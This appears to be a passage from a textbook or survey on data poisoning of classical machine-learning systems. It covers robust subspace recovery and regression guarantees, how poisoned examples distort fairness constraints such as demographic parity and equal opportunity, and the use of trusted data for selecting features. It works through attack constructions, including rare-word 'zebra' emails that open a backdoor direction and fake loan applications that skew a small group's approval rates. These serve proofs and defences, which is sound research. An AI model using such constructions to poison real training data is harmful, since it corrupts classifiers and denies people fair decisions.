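Liu, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, worked out exactly when a learner can still recover the true subspace. Suppose first that the n clean examples lie exactly in a k-dimensional subspace, and the attacker adds n₁ more. Let m be the largest number of clean examples that fit into only k − 1 dimensions. Recovery is possible if and only if

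n₁ + m < n

For example, suppose 1,000 clean emails span 50 dimensions, but only 30 of them contain the word "invoice", and the other 970 span 49 dimensions. The attacker adds 30 emails containing "zebra", a word that never occurs in clean emails, and otherwise keeps them within those 49 dimensions. The data now contains two sets of 1,000 emails that each span 50 dimensions, one with "invoice" and one with "zebra", and no algorithm can identify the clean set more than half the time. If the learner chooses the wrong set, the filter loses a useful word and gains a direction that clean emails don't use, which a backdoor attacker needs.

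With only 29 poisoned emails, the attack fails. The learner looks for 1,000 emails that fit into 50 dimensions, and any such set includes at least 971 clean ones. At most 970 clean emails fit into 49 dimensions, so the clean emails in the set must span the whole true subspace.

The number of poisoned examples the learner can tolerate therefore depends on the least common direction in the subspace. If no set of 50 clean emails lay in a 49-dimensional subspace, m would be 49 and the learner could tolerate 950 poisoned emails instead of 29.

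Real data rarely fit a subspace exactly, so Liu and colleagues also give a condition for noisy data. They compare two distances:

- the distance between all the clean data and the true subspace, which measures the noise
- the smallest distance between any n − n₁ clean examples and a wrong subspace of the same dimension

Recovery is possible if and only if the second distance is greater than the first. Otherwise, the attacker can put all the poison in the wrong subspace, which then fits n examples at least as well as the true one. The attacker can therefore easily replace a direction in which the clean data barely vary, even if that direction matters for the prediction.

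Recovering the subspace isn't enough, because the attacker can also place examples inside it and give them false values to predict. Liu and colleagues therefore fit the regression to the n examples with the smallest errors and ignore the rest. Their bound on the squared prediction error is proportional to

σ² × (1 + 1/√(1 − ε))²

where σ measures the noise in the values to be predicted. Compared with no poison, the bound is about 5% higher at ε = 10% and 46% higher at ε = 50%.

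The exact method searches through subsets of the data, which takes exponential time. The practical version alternates between fitting a model and discarding the examples that fit worst, and it may settle on a poor solution. In tests on artificial data with 400 examples and a true rank of 10, it identified every poisoned example, even when there were 150 of them. The developer had to assume a rank at least as high as the true one and no more clean examples than there really were. Assuming too high a rank could leave room for an attacker's direction alongside the true ones. The poisoned inputs in these tests came from a random subspace that partly overlapped the true one, so they were not the worst an attacker could design.

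Carnerero-Cano and colleagues object more generally that the assumptions behind guarantees for robust regression seldom hold when attackers also try to avoid detection.

Later researchers have looked for faster methods with guarantees. Maunu and Lerman (2019), in *Robust Subspace Recovery with Adversarial Outliers*, derived limits on exact recovery and proposed two practical estimators. One is a variant of RANSAC, which fits models to small random samples and keeps one that fits much of the data. The RANSAC variant has the better guarantees without noise, while the other estimator tolerates small amounts of noise. *RANSAC Revisited* (2025) addresses noise and adversarial examples together, and aims for an error that depends on the size of the noise but not on what the adversarial examples look like.

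### Fairness constraints and small groups

A fairness constraint removes classifiers that treat groups of people too differently. The learner usually measures this treatment on the training data, so poison can make a fair classifier look unfair. Three common constraints are:

- **Demographic parity:** the classifier approves the same share of each group.
- **Equal opportunity:** it approves the same share of the deserving members of each group.
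- **Equalized odds:** it also approves the same share of the undeserving members of each group.

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, studied these constraints, apart from equalized odds, under malicious noise. Here the attacker can falsify an example's group as well as its features and label. (The papers on this subject write α for the noise rate, but η keeps its earlier meaning here.) They constructed a class of two classifiers for which every proper learner, meaning one that returns a member of the class, can fail on some source of data. With probability at least one half, the attack raises the error by at least η/(1 − η) and the gap in approval rates by at least

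η / (2P(1 − P)(1 − η))

where P is the smaller group's share of the population. These formulas hold until the gap has grown by 100 percentage points. With 1% noise, the error rises by about 1 point whatever the group's size. But the gap grows by 2 points if the groups are equal, by 11 points if the smaller group makes up 5% of the population, and by 100 points if it makes up 0.5%. As in the newsletter example, the attacker makes two different situations look identical, and more data doesn't help.

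In another construction, the attack widens the gap by η/(2P), or 10 points for a group of 5%. Accuracy stays at its highest possible level, so a developer who monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack.

Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, describe Konstantinov and Lampert's earlier result as a constant loss of accuracy for proper learners that doesn't shrink with the noise rate η. In Konstantinov and Lampert's theorems, however, the extra error is of order η, while the extra unfairness can be very large. But a learner that must satisfy the fairness constraint exactly can lose a great deal of accuracy.

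Suppose a bank has 10,000 clean loan applications, 200 of them from group B and the rest from group A. Half the applicants in each group are creditworthy. The class contains a perfect classifier, which approves 50% of each group, and one that rejects everybody. The attacker adds 100 applications from creditworthy members of B. On the poisoned data, the perfect classifier approves 200 of 300 applicants from B, or 67%, compared with 50% from A. It fails the parity test, so the learner has to reject everybody, and the error on clean data rises from 0% to 50%.

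Blum and colleagues avoid this by enlarging the class. Their learner may follow a classifier from H most of the time and otherwise make a random decision, with probabilities that differ by group. In the example, it can follow the perfect classifier but reject a random quarter of the applicants from B whom that classifier would approve. The apparent approval rate for B falls from 67% to 50%, which satisfies the constraint. Of the 10,000 clean decisions, 25 change, so the error is 0.25%.

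The same 100 added applications have these effects when group B is larger:

| Clean applications from B | Apparent approval rate for B | Clean decisions changed by randomising |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 66.7% | 25 |
| 1,000 | 54.5% | 42 |
| 5,000 | 51.0% | 48 |

An attacker can distort the figures for a small group more easily, but correcting them affects fewer people. These effects roughly cancel, so the loss of accuracy under demographic parity is of order η, the noise rate, for groups of any size. Blum and colleagues prove that the loss is at most 2η/(1 − η), or about 2% when η is 1%.

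This guarantee covers accuracy, but the classifier is fair only on the poisoned data. In the first row of the table, the bank actually approves 37.5% of applicants from B and 50% from A. The attacker has barely affected overall accuracy but has caused the bank to deny loans to a quarter of the creditworthy people in B.

Randomising helps less under equal opportunity. Suppose B has 1,000 of the 10,000 clean applications, and the attacker adds 100 copies of bad applications from B, labelled creditworthy. The perfect classifier rejects these copies, so it appears to approve only 500 of B's 600 creditworthy applicants, compared with all 4,500 of A's. The learner can approve everyone in B, which gives 500 bad loans, or reject a sixth of A's creditworthy applicants, which turns away 750 good customers. Its lowest possible error is 5%, about five times the noise rate.

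Blum and colleagues prove that if deserving people aren't too rare in any group, the loss under equal opportunity is of order √η, where η is the noise rate. They also prove that no learner can improve on this order. The loss is largest relative to the noise when η is small. In a similar construction with 0.01% noise and a group of 1%, the error is 0.5%, or 50 times the noise rate.

Under equalized odds, even a randomised learner can lose a constant amount of accuracy. If B has only 100 of the 10,000 applications, the attacker can copy each one with the opposite label. Every classifier then appears to approve the same share of good and bad applicants in B. Equalized odds requires the same in A, so the classifier gets half of all its decisions wrong.

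Calibration, which requires predicted probabilities to match actual frequencies in each group, reduces accuracy by only order η. The learner can correct each group separately, so damage to predictions for group B doesn't affect those for group A.

Some fairness conditions make a learner more robust. Multiaccuracy requires a predictor's errors to be uncorrelated with every classifier in H. Blanc shows that achieving multiaccuracy is essentially equivalent to achieving the best possible error when an attacker corrupts only labels.

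Recent papers confirm that the location of the noise matters. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) compares noise spread evenly over two groups with the same total amount concentrated in one. Under equalized odds, the best rule remains available when the noise is spread evenly, but only rules that ignore the data remain when it is concentrated. This noise affects the information available for each decision, not the training set, but the result matches Blum and colleagues' finding.

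*Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) trains a model to satisfy a fairness constraint across a range of data distributions near the observed one. This can guarantee approximate fairness when some group labels are wrong, but wrong group labels are a weaker threat than an attacker who can insert whole examples. *Fairis* (2026) considers models that several participants train together, and warns that a rule for combining their contributions fairly gives a malicious participant something new to attack.

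### Keeping the choice out of the attacker's reach

A developer should fix the restriction in advance or estimate it from data that the attacker can't reach. In the malware experiment, Xiao and colleagues took their 114 keywords from the 1,000 oldest files and excluded those files from the training sets, so the attack could not change the list. It could change only which of those keywords LASSO later selected using the poisoned files.

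The same rule explains why the outlier filter of Steinhardt and colleagues worked with the true class averages but failed with poisoned ones. It also explains why cross-validation on poisoned data is a poor way to choose λ. Selecting features on one half of a poisoned training set and training on the other doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can poison both halves.

Choosing a restriction can require less trusted data than training a classifier, or data that are cheaper to collect. A subspace can be estimated without labels. In the "invoice" example, 3% of clean emails contain the rare word, so a sample of about 100 trusted emails would have a 95% chance of including it. Demographic parity requires only the applicants' features and groups. With 400 trusted applications from group B, the bank could estimate a 50% approval rate with a standard error of 2.5 points, which is enough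 to detect the 17-point distortion in the example. However, if B makes up 2% of applicants, a random sample would need about 20,000 trusted applications to include 400 from B.

Trusted data also go out of date. New malware may use keywords missing from a list based on old files, but updating the list from recent files gives the attacker another chance to influence it.
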